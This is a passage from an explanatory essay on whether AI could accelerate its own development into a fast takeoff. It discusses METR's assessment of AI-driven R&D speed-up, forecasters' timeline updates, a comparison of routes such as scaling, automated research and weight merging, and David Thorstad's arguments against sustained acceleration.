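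Research does not become twice as fast when agents do half the tasks, because the remaining work can delay everything else. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Research taste may therefore be a temporary bottleneck.

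For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying data from Anthropic and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

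The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the explanation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes roughly ten times as much research labour. Computing power continues to grow at its usual rate, so if it provides half of all progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software research depends equally on labour and experiments, tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to ten because ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported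 a speed-up of about twelve times.

This is impressive evidence that AI can do useful research, but it also shows how quickly returns diminish. By the same reasoning, making six years of progress in a week would take about 390,000 times as much labour, even if ideas did not become harder to find.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its predictions because of METR's findings. Its model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach certain milestones and then how much AI speeds up progress towards later ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began to set the first milestone, automated coding, using trends in company revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers.

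Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They kept only the model runs that matched the new figure. In the median remaining run, AI that outperforms a company's human researchers arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

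After weighing these methods, all the forecasters expect such AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This would be extremely rapid change, but over months rather than days.

The filtered result deserves less confidence than the simpler ones. The few runs that matched had unusual settings, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why the model was wrong. If METR's figure is too high, or if Anthropic's acceleration has another cause, the filter selected the wrong runs.

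### The routes compared

The table compares the routes by how they produce gains and what a takeoff within days would require.

| Route | Source of gains | Cycle time | Main cost | Likely ceiling | Needed for a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More compute, data and parameters | Months or longer per base model | Chips, power and data centres | Supply of hardware and money | A large stock of unused hardware |
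| Automated AI research | Better algorithms and data | Hours for small experiments, months for large models | Computing power for experiments | Limits of software on the available hardware | High r, weak bottlenecks and very fast training |
| Weight merging | Skills of the parent models | Minutes to days | Testing merges and training new parents | Mostly the parents' combined skills | A rapid supply of parents with new skills |
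| Self-modifying agents | Better scaffolds | Hours | Testing each version | The frozen base model | Rapid improvement of the base model too |
| Agent teams | Division of labour and checking | Hours or days | Running many agents | Shared errors and sequential work | A quick way to turn group results into better agents |
| Brain emulation | Copying, speed and altered brains | Seconds to years | Scanning and hardware | Human level at first | Efficient emulation and plenty of hardware |
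| Embryo selection | Existing genetic variants | Six months, then twenty years to grow up | Laboratory work and raising children | Useful variants among the donors | Nothing could make it fast enough |

Scaling is the most dependable route, but hardware arrives too slowly for a takeoff in days. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that computing power for AI grows about 2.6% a week, or 4.5% including better algorithms. A sudden jump would require hardware that developers already had but could not use well. A new algorithm might let them use it well, but then the speed would come from the algorithm as much as from the hardware.

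Automated AI research has the best chance of sustained acceleration because it can improve every kind of software, including base models. Training time limits its speed. A 90-day training run would have to become 90 times as fast to fit into a day, which takes about 6.5 doublings of efficiency. Developers could use those doublings to shorten training, but then the doublings would not increase ability. When Forethought added faster retraining to its model, the probabilities of several years' progress within one year barely changed, so training time is a serious obstacle mainly to much faster takeoffs.

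Merging has the opposite strengths. The search for one Darwin model took five hours, so a merging loop could run many generations in a week. But although Gilestro's lineages learned faster with merging, they ended up no better than without it, and Hu and colleagues' population soon ran out of useful differences. To keep improving, a merging loop needs newly trained parents, and training them takes much longer than merging them. Merging could still save automated researchers some time in each cycle by combining discoveries from parallel training runs.

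Self-modifying agents could take over more of that research. If they also designed training runs, their better scaffolds would help produce better base models. The system would then be a form of automated AI research and would depend on r and computing power in the same way.

A team of agents can start work as soon as a developer has the hardware to run it. But at Forethought's median value of p, having a thousand times as many researchers would make software progress only about eight times as fast. In the same model, having each researcher think a thousand times as fast would make progress about 32 times as fast, because faster researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Teams are therefore more useful for starting a takeoff than for accelerating it, unless their discoveries are used to build more capable agents.

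Emulated engineers would face the same returns to research as other AI systems, so their progress would accelerate only if r is above 1. Emulation may also arrive decades after automated AI research.

Embryo selection could contribute only to a slow takeoff, because the children would need twenty years to grow up.

Automated AI researchers could also use selection, for example by applying AlphaEvolve's method to training algorithms. Forethought's model does not specify how its AI researchers find improvements, so any benefit from selection would appear as a larger initial speed-up or a higher r.

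However, scarce hardware limits selection, because every trial uses computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, intelligent labour grows quickly while the hardware stays fixed. Researchers would then have good reason to predict which changes will work and test fewer of them, using broad selection only where tests need little computing power.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

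The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such process would accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the claim that intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for a long period is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not provided.

One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists found that keeping chip density doubling at a steady rate took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows this pattern, improved systems will have to do more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress.

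The example is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Progress in chips did not accelerate, because people did the research and their number did not grow with chip density. Progress can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, if the products of those ideas do the research. But r could be far lower for AI software than for chips, as Forethought's estimate suggests.

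Thorstad also argues that one part of a system can hold back the rest. An AI might become much better at writing code without becoming better at choosing experiments, and the slower skill would then limit its progress. Forethought replies that developers need only one route that works, and can move effort to scaffolds or data if experiments become a bottleneck. Switching helps only if the other routes have enough room for improvement. Five rounds of scaffold evolution, for example, did little to improve strong models' performance on command-line tasks.

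Physical limits also make endless acceleration impossible, since computers need energy, materials and space. Forethought's model includes a limit for this reason. But a process can stop well short of endless growth and still transform AI. Even three years' worth of progress in one year would matter, although Thorstad could fairly deny that it was a singularity.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power often brings only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time computing power doubles. If intelligence works the same way, an explosion in effective compute might produce only gradual growth in intelligence.

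Whether takeoff is fast then depends on what those steady gains allow a system to do. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that making every employee as good as the best one would speed up progress sixfold. A modest difference in intelligence could therefore have a large effect on research. The survey covers only the range of human ability, and no comparable evidence exists for researchers far beyond it.

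METR's findings partly meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, because they suggest that AI already speeds up its own development. But one doubling of the pace is far from sustained acceleration. A stronger test would be whether the pace doubles again, in less time than the first doubling took, while growth in hardware stays the same.
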